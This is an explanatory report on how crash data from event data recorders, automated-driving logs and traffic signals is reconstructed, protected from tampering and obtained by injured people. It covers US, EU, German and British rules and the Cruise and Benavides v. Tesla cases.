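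US manufacturers do not have to make this change yet. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced the original deadline of September 2027 with a gradual schedule. The longer record will be required in 25% of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028, rising each September to 50% in 2029, 75% in 2030 and 100% in 2031. Small-volume manufacturers have until September 2032. Five-second records will remain common for many years after that, because older cars will still be on the road.

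The 20-second period comes from research by Virginia Tech for NHTSA. In a sample of real crashes, five-second records missed the start of steering in 64% of junction crashes, 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, objected that the sample relied on old recorders and on cars without modern safety systems. The researchers also counted the start of steering as missed whenever the wheel was already turned five seconds before the crash, which could include a car following a bend.

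The Virginia Tech team then used data from ordinary driving to measure how long drivers take to approach and cross a junction. The median was 12.6 to 15.1 seconds, depending on the number of lanes, and even at the widest junctions 90% of drivers took no more than 18.6 seconds. A 20-second record would therefore usually show the whole approach. It is less clear how often an investigator needs the whole approach to determine fault, and General Motors told NHTSA that eight seconds was more than sufficient.

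In Europe, all new cars and light vans have needed an event data recorder since July 2024, according to NHTSA. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that manages international vehicle rules, keeps the five-second period and two readings a second but requires more fields, including steering, acceleration, the car's rotation, and the status of emergency braking and several automated steering functions. The recorder must have room for at least three events and be impossible to switch off. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a 2026 proposal to update the rules and reports that governments and industry still disagree about how often recorders should take readings.

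Regulation 160 does not cover the date, time or location of the crash, or the identity of the driver or vehicle. This protects privacy, but an investigator needs other evidence to establish where the car was and what colour the traffic light was.

Many collisions with pedestrians also leave no record. Under Regulation 160, a crash triggers the recorder if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or if the car deploys an air bag or a similar safety device. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h slows by only about 1.4 km/h, even if the pedestrian ends up moving at the same speed as the car. The regulation adds a trigger for devices that protect people outside the car, such as a pop-up bonnet, but many cars don't have such a device.

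### Records of who or what was driving

Part 563 has no field that records whether an automated system was driving. When NHTSA proposed the longer recording period in 2022, several organisations asked it to add data about automated systems. The agency replied in the 2024 rule that new fields were outside the scope of the change.

A driving-mode record shows whether the automated system was on. UN Regulation 157 requires one in cars with automated lane keeping, which controls steering and speed for long periods on motorways and similar roads. UNECE says the system is "in primary control of the vehicle" while it is on. The regulation has applied since January 2021, and a treaty record from the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

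*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that such a record includes changes of control and requests to take over, as well as when the system starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Unlike an ordinary event data recorder, it can cover minor collisions and failures without a crash. Regulation 157 requires times to be recorded only to the nearest second and allows an error of one second either way. A car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres in one second, so the entries may not show the exact order of events just before impact.

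The order of events matters when control passes from the system to a person. The UK Department for Transport's *Driving mode transition information relative to collision investigation* (2026) describes a crash in which the car alerted its driver in three stages. The first stage lasted five seconds and the second lasted eight. A recorder that keeps only the last five seconds of data would have lost everything from the first stage by the time the third began.

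A driving-mode record can also be accurate but misleading. If a person grabs the wheel one second before impact, the record will show that a human was driving. But almost nobody could assess the danger and avoid a crash in one second, so the system may still be responsible for requesting a takeover too late. If the system made the request 15 seconds earlier and the person ignored the request, the person's share of the blame is probably larger.

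Chen and Hynd write that a record showing the automated system in control would establish that the manufacturer is legally liable or, in Great Britain, the company authorised to put the system on the road. In places where the claimant must also prove a defect, that record would not be enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the data could help to determine liability but that this was not the main purpose of the requirements.

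UN Regulation 185, a broader regulation on automated driving, covers city driving, including situations that Regulation 157 doesn't, such as a robotaxi turning left. UN News (2026) reports that Regulation 185 requires vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. Governments adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

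The new rules should also preserve some video. A 2026 proposal to amend the draft would require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Delegates also amended the data-recording specifications before the June vote. The US has no equivalent requirement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a parallel UN technical regulation could apply there only after a separate national process.

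### Sensor logs, signal logs and received messages

An automated driving system's sensor log can show what the vehicle detected, what it predicted other road users would do and how it planned to respond. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US transport accidents, found that the car's automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. An event data recorder could have shown the car's speed and braking but not this classification error.

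Many modern traffic signal controllers can log each change of light to a tenth of a second. The log shows which light the controller switched on, but an investigator may still need video or maintenance records to check that the lamp worked. Vehicles and roadside units may also have saved V2X messages, including signal timings and safety broadcasts from nearby cars.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
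|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, accelerator and brake just before the crash; force of the impact | Location, time of day, traffic lights and other vehicles |
| Driving-mode record | Whether a person or a system was driving; requests to take over | Why the system acted as it did |
| Sensor log | What the vehicle detected and planned; often video of lights and traffic | Anything hidden from the sensors or not kept by the operator |
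| Signal controller's log | Which light was on, and when | Where the vehicles were; whether the lamp worked |
| Received V2X messages | Positions and speeds that other vehicles reported; signal timings | Vehicles without radios; errors in the sender's own data |

### Reconstructing a disputed green light

Suppose that after the robotaxi and the oncoming car collide, the robotaxi's operator says it had a green arrow for the left turn, while the injured driver says oncoming traffic had a green light. The signals at this junction never show both at once. The following numbers are invented but plausible.

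An investigator can use the impact to align the two vehicles' records, because both vehicles recorded the sudden change in speed. The robotaxi's log uses satellite time and records the impact at 14:05:12.0. The other car's event data recorder doesn't record the time of day, but it does record how long before the impact it took each reading, so the investigator can match its readings to the robotaxi's log.

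The signal controller's clock needs a separate check, since it can drift by several seconds if nobody synchronises it. The robotaxi's camera shows the arrow turning green at 14:05:09.4, but the controller logged the change at 14:05:12.8. The controller's clock was therefore 3.4 seconds fast. To make sure, the investigator compares other signal changes in the video with the controller's log and finds the same difference each time.

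Investigators can then calculate when each vehicle entered the junction. Debris and lidar data place the impact 18 metres beyond the other car's stop line and 8 metres beyond the robotaxi's. The other car's recorder shows a constant 15 m/s with the brake off, so the car crossed its stop line 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2 seconds before impact. The robotaxi was moving at a constant 5 m/s, so it crossed its stop line 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 seconds before impact.

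| Event | With the controller's clock uncorrected | With the clock corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Other car's light turns red | 14:05:11.3 | 14:05:07.9 |
| Robotaxi's arrow turns green | 14:05:12.8 | 14:05:09.4 |
| Robotaxi crosses its stop line | 14:05:10.4 | 14:05:10.4 |
| Other car crosses its stop line | 14:05:10.8 | 14:05:10.8 |
| Impact | 14:05:12.0 | 14:05:12.0 |

With the uncorrected times, the robotaxi seems to have entered the intersection 2.4 seconds before its green arrow, and the other car seems to have entered on yellow. With the corrected times, the robotaxi entered one second after its arrow turned green, and the other car entered 2.9 seconds after its light turned red. An investigator who doesn't align the clocks can reach the wrong conclusion about fault even if both vehicles' data and the controller's log are otherwise accurate.

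The driving-mode record shows that the automated system was on throughout, as expected with nobody in the driver's seat. The investigator also checks whether a remote worker sent the robotaxi any instructions.

### Clock and position errors

At 15 m/s, a clock offset of 0.1 seconds shifts a vehicle's reconstructed position by 1.5 metres. The controller's 3.4-second error would shift the other car's position by 51 metres, from inside the junction to well before it.

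Smaller errors remain after the correction. If the robotaxi's camera takes ten frames a second, the light could have changed at any point in the 0.1 seconds between two frames. An error of one metre in the point of impact changes the other car's calculated crossing time by about 0.07 seconds. Regulation 160 allows an error of 1 km/h in recorded speed, which changes the crossing time by another 0.02 seconds. Even if all three errors act in the same direction, they add up to about 0.2 seconds. The other car entered 2.9 seconds after red, so these errors don't change the conclusion. If it had entered 0.1 seconds after red, the dispute could not have been settled from the data.

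The calculation is also easier because the other car did not brake. US and UN rules allow a recorder to take a reading up to 0.1 seconds earlier or 1.0 second later than its label indicates, so a reading labelled one second before impact could come from any time between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself. This makes little difference if the speed is constant, but an investigator may be unable to tell exactly when a car began to brake. Recorded speed can also be wrong if the wheels lock or slide, because cars usually calculate it from wheel rotation.

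Satellite positions can add larger errors, sometimes several metres among tall buildings. At 15 m/s, an error of five metres along the road shifts the timing by a third of a second, and an error of three metres to the side can put a car in the wrong lane. It is safer to measure back from the point of impact, as in this example, and use satellite data mainly for the time.

### Whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash

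Suppose a driver runs a red light and collides with a robotaxi. The robotaxi may still have had a chance to stop. A truck in the facing left-turn lane hid the other car until the car crossed its stop line, so the robotaxi's lidar first detected it 1.2 seconds before the collision, when the robotaxi was still 6 metres from the point of impact.

A vehicle moving at 5 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 5² ÷ (2 × 6) = 2.1 metres to stop. This leaves 3.9 metres, or just under 0.8 seconds, to react. An attentive person who takes about 1.5 seconds to react could not have avoided the collision. An automated system that reacts in 0.5 seconds could have stopped with 1.4 metres to spare, but the sensor log shows that the robotaxi never braked.

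The result now depends on whom the court compares the robotaxi with. If the standard is a careful human driver, the robotaxi's operator has a strong defence, because a human would also have crashed. Courts already know this standard, and it avoids penalising a company for crashes that no person could have prevented. The injured driver would argue that a computer should use its faster reactions, and that ordinary automated systems would have braked in time. In a product defect claim, this argument may succeed if another design could feasibly have braked in time.

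Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is for approving vehicles and does not by itself decide who pays after a crash. A court could also ask whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly when a truck blocked the view, although a green arrow gives drivers good reason to expect oncoming traffic to stop.

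A court that divides fault would probably assign most of it to the other driver. It might assign some to the operator, depending on the legal standard and on why the robotaxi failed to brake.

### What data from other vehicles adds

Messages from the other car could have helped prevent this crash. At 15 m/s, with hard braking at 6 m/s², that car needed almost 19 metres to stop. About 2.4 seconds before impact, it was already too close to its stop line to stop in time. A safety broadcast would have given the car's position and speed while the truck still hid it, so the robotaxi could have had about twice as long to react. A log of received messages would also show whether the robotaxi had this information and failed to use it.

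A saved broadcast gives investigators a copy of the robotaxi's position and speed that its owner does not control. The copy is only partly independent, because the data comes from the robotaxi's own sensors. Camera footage of the collision from a bus would be better evidence, since it was recorded separately and the bus's owner has no obvious interest in the result. If the bus also saved the junction's timing messages with satellite timestamps, investigators could check the controller's clock without relying on the robotaxi's operator.

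A valid digital signature proves that an authorised device sent a message, but the position in it may still be wrong. A faulty sensor can produce a false position, as can an attacker who controls the vehicle or interferes with its satellite signal. An investigator can test a suspicious message by checking whether the movement it reports is physically possible. If two broadcasts sent 0.1 seconds apart give positions 12 metres apart, the car would have had to travel at 432 km/h.

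Investigators can rarely treat the absence of a message as evidence that no vehicle was there. Few vehicles on the road send broadcasts, so a car without a radio may have been present. If a car did send a message, a building may have blocked the signal, or the receiver may not have saved it.

### Driving software without readable reasons

In some automated driving systems, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. If the robotaxi worked this way, its log might show that it detected the other car but wrongly predicted that the car would stop. Other systems use one large neural network that has learned from examples to turn sensor data more or less directly into steering and braking. The network's calculations may contain no step that a person can read as a prediction or a reason.

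Investigators can still test the network by running the saved sensor data through the same software version, then removing the truck, changing the other car's speed or making it visible earlier to see when the software brakes. If it brakes whenever the truck is missing, the truck probably affected its decision. This shows what would have changed the outcome, which may be enough to support a defect claim, but it does not show that the network "believed" the other car would stop. The test requires the operator to keep the exact software version and enough of the original sensor data.

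Regulators are still working on this problem. GlobalAutoRegs describes a document on gaps in UN Regulation 185 for driving systems based on a single network. One gap is the lack of explicit quality requirements for training data. Better training records could help an investigator find out whether a network was trained on many examples of cars running red lights, but they wouldn't show exactly why it failed to brake for one in a particular collision.

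### Showing that nobody altered a log

The operator often holds the best evidence, so an injured person may doubt that it is complete. Event data recorders have some physical protection. Regulation 160 also requires data from a crash that deploys an air bag to be locked so that later events cannot overwrite it, but it does not require a digital signature that would reveal later changes.

According to NHTSA's 2026 rule, a vehicle standards group at the engineering association IEEE told the agency that someone could use a car's diagnostic port to delete crash data, and proposed encrypted keys to control access. The keys would make it harder for outsiders to tamper with the data, but a manufacturer or operator that holds them could still alter it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable.

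Such a log uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short digital fingerprint. Even a tiny change in the data produces a different fingerprint. If xₙ is the newest log entry and hₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint, the new fingerprint is:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, xₙ)

Here H is the hash function. Since each fingerprint depends on the previous one, changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. An operator could recalculate them all, so the vehicle must regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as a regulator or insurer. If the operator later changes the log, the log's fingerprints will no longer match the copy already sent. The fingerprint does not reveal where the vehicle went.

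A related method lets the operator disclose a short part of a log and prove that it came from the original. The vehicle divides a day's log into 86,400 one-second pieces and calculates a fingerprint for each. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one is left, which it sends to the outside party. To prove that a piece belongs to the log, the operator needs only 17 other fingerprints, or 544 bytes if each is 32 bytes long. A court could check the 30 seconds around the crash without receiving data from the rest of the passenger's journey. Web browsers rely on the same structure to check public logs of website certificates.

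These methods protect data only after it enters the log. If a sensor measures the wrong speed, or the software leaves something out, the fingerprints won't reveal the error. An operator can also alter recent entries before the vehicle sends the next fingerprint, so a vehicle should send one immediately after detecting a collision. Fingerprints can show that part of the log is missing, but they cannot restore video or lidar data that the operator deleted.

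## Who can obtain the crash record

Even a complete and unaltered log helps an injured person only if they can obtain it. After a collision with a robotaxi, the likely defendant holds most of the evidence and knows which files exist, where they are and how to read them, while the injured person may not know what to ask for. The evidence is spread more evenly when two people collide in ordinary cars, because each car has its own recorder.

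Regulators have a similar problem because they learn about many crashes from the companies involved. Two American cases, one involving a regulator and the other a court, show how relying on companies for this information can go wrong.

### Cruise's report of the October 2023 collision

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the prosecutors' account in Local News Matters (2024), the robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

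Several people could share the blame for the first part of this collision, including the hit-and-run driver and the woman herself. The robotaxi's software seems the most likely cause of the dragging.

Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA. Its report described the collision but left out the second movement and the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. An official who read only that report would have thought the robotaxi had stopped after a crash someone else caused.

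Cruise had video of the whole event. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff tried to play the video at those meetings over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone.

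The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that it charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise admitted this in November 2024 and agreed to pay $500,000. In return, the government deferred prosecution for three years. Cruise also had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. Officials gave the company credit for promptly investigating itself after the false report.

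NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty and ordered Cruise to explain how it would improve its crash reporting, as Chapman reports in *NHTSA* (2024). The two payments total $2 million, which is little compared with the billions General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. California suspended its driverless permit three weeks after the crash, after officials had seen the full video. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. A company that hides a crash therefore has a great deal to lose, but only if someone outside the company eventually sees the recording.

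### Benavides v. Tesla

The second case involved driver assistance, which requires a person to supervise the car at all times. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the company's Autopilot system in Key Largo, Florida. He looked away to search for a phone he had dropped. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV and then two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

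Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective, and sought the data that would show what the system had detected and done. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer normally compiles a "snapshot" file after a crash and sends it to Tesla, whose software unpacks the file and distributes the contents across the company's servers. An index lists each snapshot by the computer's identification number, and the stored files also carry a trip number. Tesla can use the data to make an augmented video, which is camera footage overlaid with what the car's systems detected and planned.

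The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and video in May 2023. Tesla produced footage from the front camera and a diagnostic log, but said it could not find a snapshot under either number and concluded that the car had never sent one. Tesla repeated in court in May 2024 that it had nothing more to produce.

The dispute might have ended there if the Florida Highway Patrol had not kept the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and both sides inspected them on 30 October. Tesla found more log data but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot from the computer and found evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that it had held the data from the start of the case.

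The recovered log also contained two minutes of radar data. According to the plaintiffs, the data showed that the radar had detected the parked SUV from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. A car travelling at 62 mph covers that distance in almost four seconds. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 64 metres to stop, so the system would have had about a second and a half to start braking. Detection alone does not prove a defect, because radar also picks up signs, bridges and parked cars that are not in the way. But without the log, the plaintiffs would have had much weaker evidence about when the car could have reacted.

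The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, trying to delete it and persuading a police investigator not to ask for it. They wanted the judge to decide the case in their favour, or at least rule that Autopilot was defective. Judge Beth Bloom refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but not that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. The plaintiffs also had all the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert costs that the missing snapshot had caused.

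In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the dispute over the data had unfairly influenced the jury. Judge Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not justify punitive damages, yet the plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also pointed out that one of the plaintiffs' experts told reporters she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

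This objection is reasonable, because a company can lose a file without having built a defective car, and its handling of the file years later did not cause the crash. Juries may still find it hard to judge the car separately from the missing file, which gives companies a selfish reason to produce their data early.

Judge Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business group, filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The appeal may therefore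 reduce the damages without changing who can obtain crash data.

### American rules on access

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's permission, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and anonymised safety research. This prevents an insurer or police officer from downloading a private driver's data without asking. But a robotaxi's owner is usually a company, so the Act gives ownership of the data to the likely defendant. The Act also covers only the event data recorder, not sensor logs or telemetry.

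An injured person therefore obtains the record mainly through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A lawyer usually starts with a letter telling the company to preserve its data, because the company may otherwise delete most of a sensor log within days or weeks. After filing the lawsuit, the lawyer requests specific records. If the company refuses, a judge can order it to comply. A judge can also issue a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts examine trade secrets but not publish or reuse them.

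A litigant can use discovery to obtain almost any relevant record, including records of the fleet's earlier mistakes, but the process is slow and expensive. In Benavides, at least 17 months passed between the first request and the recovery of the snapshot. Few people could pay experts to recover such data after a crash that caused a broken wrist and $10,000 of damage. A robotaxi passenger may also have accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration, which usually allows less discovery.

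People who obtain the records cannot always use them. Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* that a Florida state judge penalised Tesla in another fatal crash case for repeatedly failing to produce vehicle test documents and then supplying them in a format "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". A crash log can be similarly hard to use if only the manufacturer's software can read it.

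Companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems and driver assistance that controls both steering and speed, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies have had five days, instead of one, to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

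NHTSA publishes much of this information, so anyone can find out that a crash happened. But the form is only the company's summary and includes no sensor log. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. In 2025 Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo published its own. Without the description, a reader cannot tell whether a car was hit from behind or dragged a pedestrian, as happened in the Cruise case.

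### German and British rules

German road traffic law requires cars with highly or fully automated driving to record the driving mode, the car's position and any technical faults in the system. After a crash, the vehicle's keeper must arrange for an injured person to receive this data if they need it for a claim. Traffic authorities can also ask for it. The data is normally kept for six months, or for three years if there has been a crash.

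This gives the injured person a direct right to a small but important part of the evidence. They have to prove only that the car was involved and that they need the data, without first proving a defect.

Germany requires much more for vehicles that can drive without anyone ready to take over. The keeper must store data, including the vehicle's speed, position, software and surroundings, when there is a crash, a near-crash, an unplanned lane change or a remote intervention. The federal vehicle authority can demand the data, and injured people can ask for what they need for their claims. This law covers near-crashes more clearly than the others described here.

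Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on officials. Ministers can require the companies behind automated vehicles to collect and share information, and officials can demand particular records. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have provided. The offence is more serious if a death or serious injury follows, and managers can be liable too. Managers in Britain could therefore face prosecution if their company left the dragging of a pedestrian out of a report, as Cruise did.

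The Act also creates statutory inspectors, modelled on air crash investigators, who can enter premises, examine vehicles and demand records. They investigate why an incident happened and how to prevent another, but do not decide who should pay. Witnesses may therefore speak more openly to them, but an injured person still has to prove their own claim or rely on the insurer's duty to pay first. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested it on a commercial fleet.

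### The EU's new presumptions of defect

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, into national law. The directive treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also take steps to protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present complex data in an understandable form.

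If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the company has disclosed its evidence but the case is so technically complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty, the court must presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely. It can presume the link between the defect and the injury on the same basis. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

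Benavides might have gone differently under these rules. Judge Bloom refused to treat Autopilot as defective partly because the plaintiffs had not proved bad faith. The EU presumption does not require bad faith, so a company could face it after an honest failure to find its own file. Tesla would have argued that the plaintiffs had everything before the trial, and a court might have agreed. Still, the risk of such a presumption gives manufacturers a strong reason to index their data properly.

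The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A robotaxi that entered service in 2025 therefore generally remains under the old directive, which has no such duty to disclose. Countries must also pass their own laws to implement the new rules. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, leaving parliament a year to pass it. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the new directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the new directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim damages from the state, but both options are much weaker than a clear right to the log.

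### Disputes over secrecy in 2026

An injured person who claims that a system is defective may also want to know how it performed in tests and on other roads. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires a person to pay attention. RDW has since recommended it to the rest of the EU. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that RDW refuses to explain how it tested the system or why it considers it safe, because this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets.

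Tesla had been asking for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025 it wanted confirmation that RDW would "never" release one of the documents, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). RDW says it decided on its own to protect the company's secrets. Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release test data.

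The secrecy matters more because other countries rely on the Dutch review. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that by October seven other EU countries had approved the system and a vote of all 27 was expected soon. RDW says it did extensive tests of its own and did not rely on Tesla's statistics, but nobody outside the authorities can check how good those tests were.

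Outside experts have been able to check some of Tesla's own research and found it weak. The company compared cars that its professional drivers drove in Europe using the system to cars that ordinary owners drove themselves. The professional drivers had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates. If human drivers have one serious crash per million miles, a system that was no safer would still have an 82% chance of having no serious crash in 200,000 miles.

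Tesla therefore used other measures in place of crashes, including hard braking, honking and how often drivers signalled. Seven traffic safety researchers examined the method for Reuters. They thought hard braking could be useful but honking and signalling were poor measures, and all seven said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. This is a good argument for publishing RDW's methods too, since independent researchers found serious weaknesses in Tesla's comparison as soon as they could see how it was made.

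Tesla has also requested confidentiality for information about its Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. According to Claims Journal, a regulatory investigation was already complicating the vehicle's launch in September 2026. In the US, a company that gives documents to NHTSA must identify the parts it considers secret and justify the request, and the agency's lawyers then decide. A company can legitimately keep the design of a new part secret, but it is harder to justify withholding how often the vehicle crashes or needs help.

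Even the data that companies report can be hard to use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, tried to calculate crash rates from reports that companies sent NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) describes how IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because, for example, the automated system was off or no real crash had happened.

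The larger problem is that companies must report crashes but not how far they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage. Waymo does, and the IIHS found that its driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. It is impossible to say whether other companies' vehicles are safer or more dangerous, because those companies do not disclose their mileage. The IIHS president, David Harkey, said the present system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Adding total driverless miles to the reports would solve much of this problem without revealing anyone's trip.

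### Trade secrets and the public interest

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A competitor with enough sensor logs could learn which risks the software is designed to take, and an attacker could look for situations the car handles badly. Raw crash figures can also mislead, because a company that recorded every scrape could look more dangerous than one that recorded almost nothing. Before the 2025 amendment, a robotaxi scraping its underside while entering a car park was counted as a crash, although few human drivers would report it.

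Companies might also respond to wider disclosure by recording less. If data from near-misses can become evidence in a lawsuit, lawyers may advise engineers not to save it, and the engineers then lose data they need to improve the software. Germany largely removes that option by making the record compulsory.

The argument for disclosure is that other road users bear the risk and never agreed to it. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that publishing RDW's tests and analysis would be in the public interest. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, said that without publication people have to trust that the regulator has "done their homework". The Cruise case showed that trusting a company to give a regulator the full story is not enough.

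Under a protective order, a court can examine a 30-second excerpt of a sensor log without making it public, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold that excerpt from an injured person. It is a stronger reason not to publish source code or thousands of hours of raw data. Regulators could routinely publish test methods, total distance and crash counts, because these reveal little about how the software works.

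### Four ways to keep crash data

Access also depends on where the data is and who can open it. The table compares four designs, which a law could also combine.

| Who controls the data | Who can block access | Who can misuse it | Are near-misses covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or operator only | The company, by refusing, delaying or searching badly | The company, or someone who breaks into its servers | Only those it chooses or has to keep |
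| The owner also has a copy | Either can withhold its own copy, but not the other's | The company, the owner, or anyone with access to the owner's account | Only if the vehicle saves them |
| An independent investigator releases it | The investigator, by not taking the case or not releasing the data | The investigator's staff, or police if the law allows reuse | Yes, if the investigator can demand them |
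| Encrypted storage that opens after a defined event | Enough key holders, by refusing; nobody can open it if the event doesn't qualify | Enough key holders working together | Only if the definition includes them |

Keeping all the data only with the manufacturer is cheap and lets its engineers learn from every near-miss, but this arrangement failed in both American cases. In Benavides, the plaintiffs succeeded only because the police happened to have a second copy.

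Car owners who received a copy of the record would not need that kind of luck, because they could show an insurer what happened without asking the manufacturer. This would do little for someone hit by a robotaxi, because the operator or a related company owns the car. The registered owner also may not be a car's only driver, and a violent partner could use a detailed record to find out where someone has been. A copy that contains only the seconds around a crash carries much less risk than one that contains every trip.

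An independent investigator can compare evidence from everyone involved and has no financial interest in the result. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this well but investigates only a small share of road crashes. US law also bars its conclusions about the cause from civil trials. Judge Bloom excluded conclusions from an earlier NTSB report on Autopilot for the Benavides trial. An investigator's factual data can still be useful in court, so releasing the log to both sides could help them more than the final report would.

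With encrypted storage, the vehicle records continuously but nobody can read the data until a crash or another defined event. Several organisations can share the key so that no single one can open the storage. One method, secret sharing, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x meets the vertical axis. The operator receives the point (1, 10), the regulator (2, 13) and a court-appointed custodian (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find 7, but one holder alone cannot, because lines through a single point can meet the axis at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

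This arrangement makes both obstruction and misuse harder. If each of the three has an independent 10% chance of refusing to help or losing its share, at least two will be available 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% if one organisation holds the whole key. If each has an independent 1% chance of misusing its share, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.03%. In practice the risks are not fully independent, since a government could pressure both a regulator and a custodian.

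The difficult part is defining the event that opens the storage. A trigger that requires an air bag to deploy will miss many pedestrian collisions and nearly all near-misses, while one that responds to any hard braking will open the storage too often to protect much. A trigger that depends on the driving software can also fail when that software fails, as might have happened when a robotaxi did not detect a woman underneath it. The law should therefore let a police report or an injured person's complaint open the storage as well.

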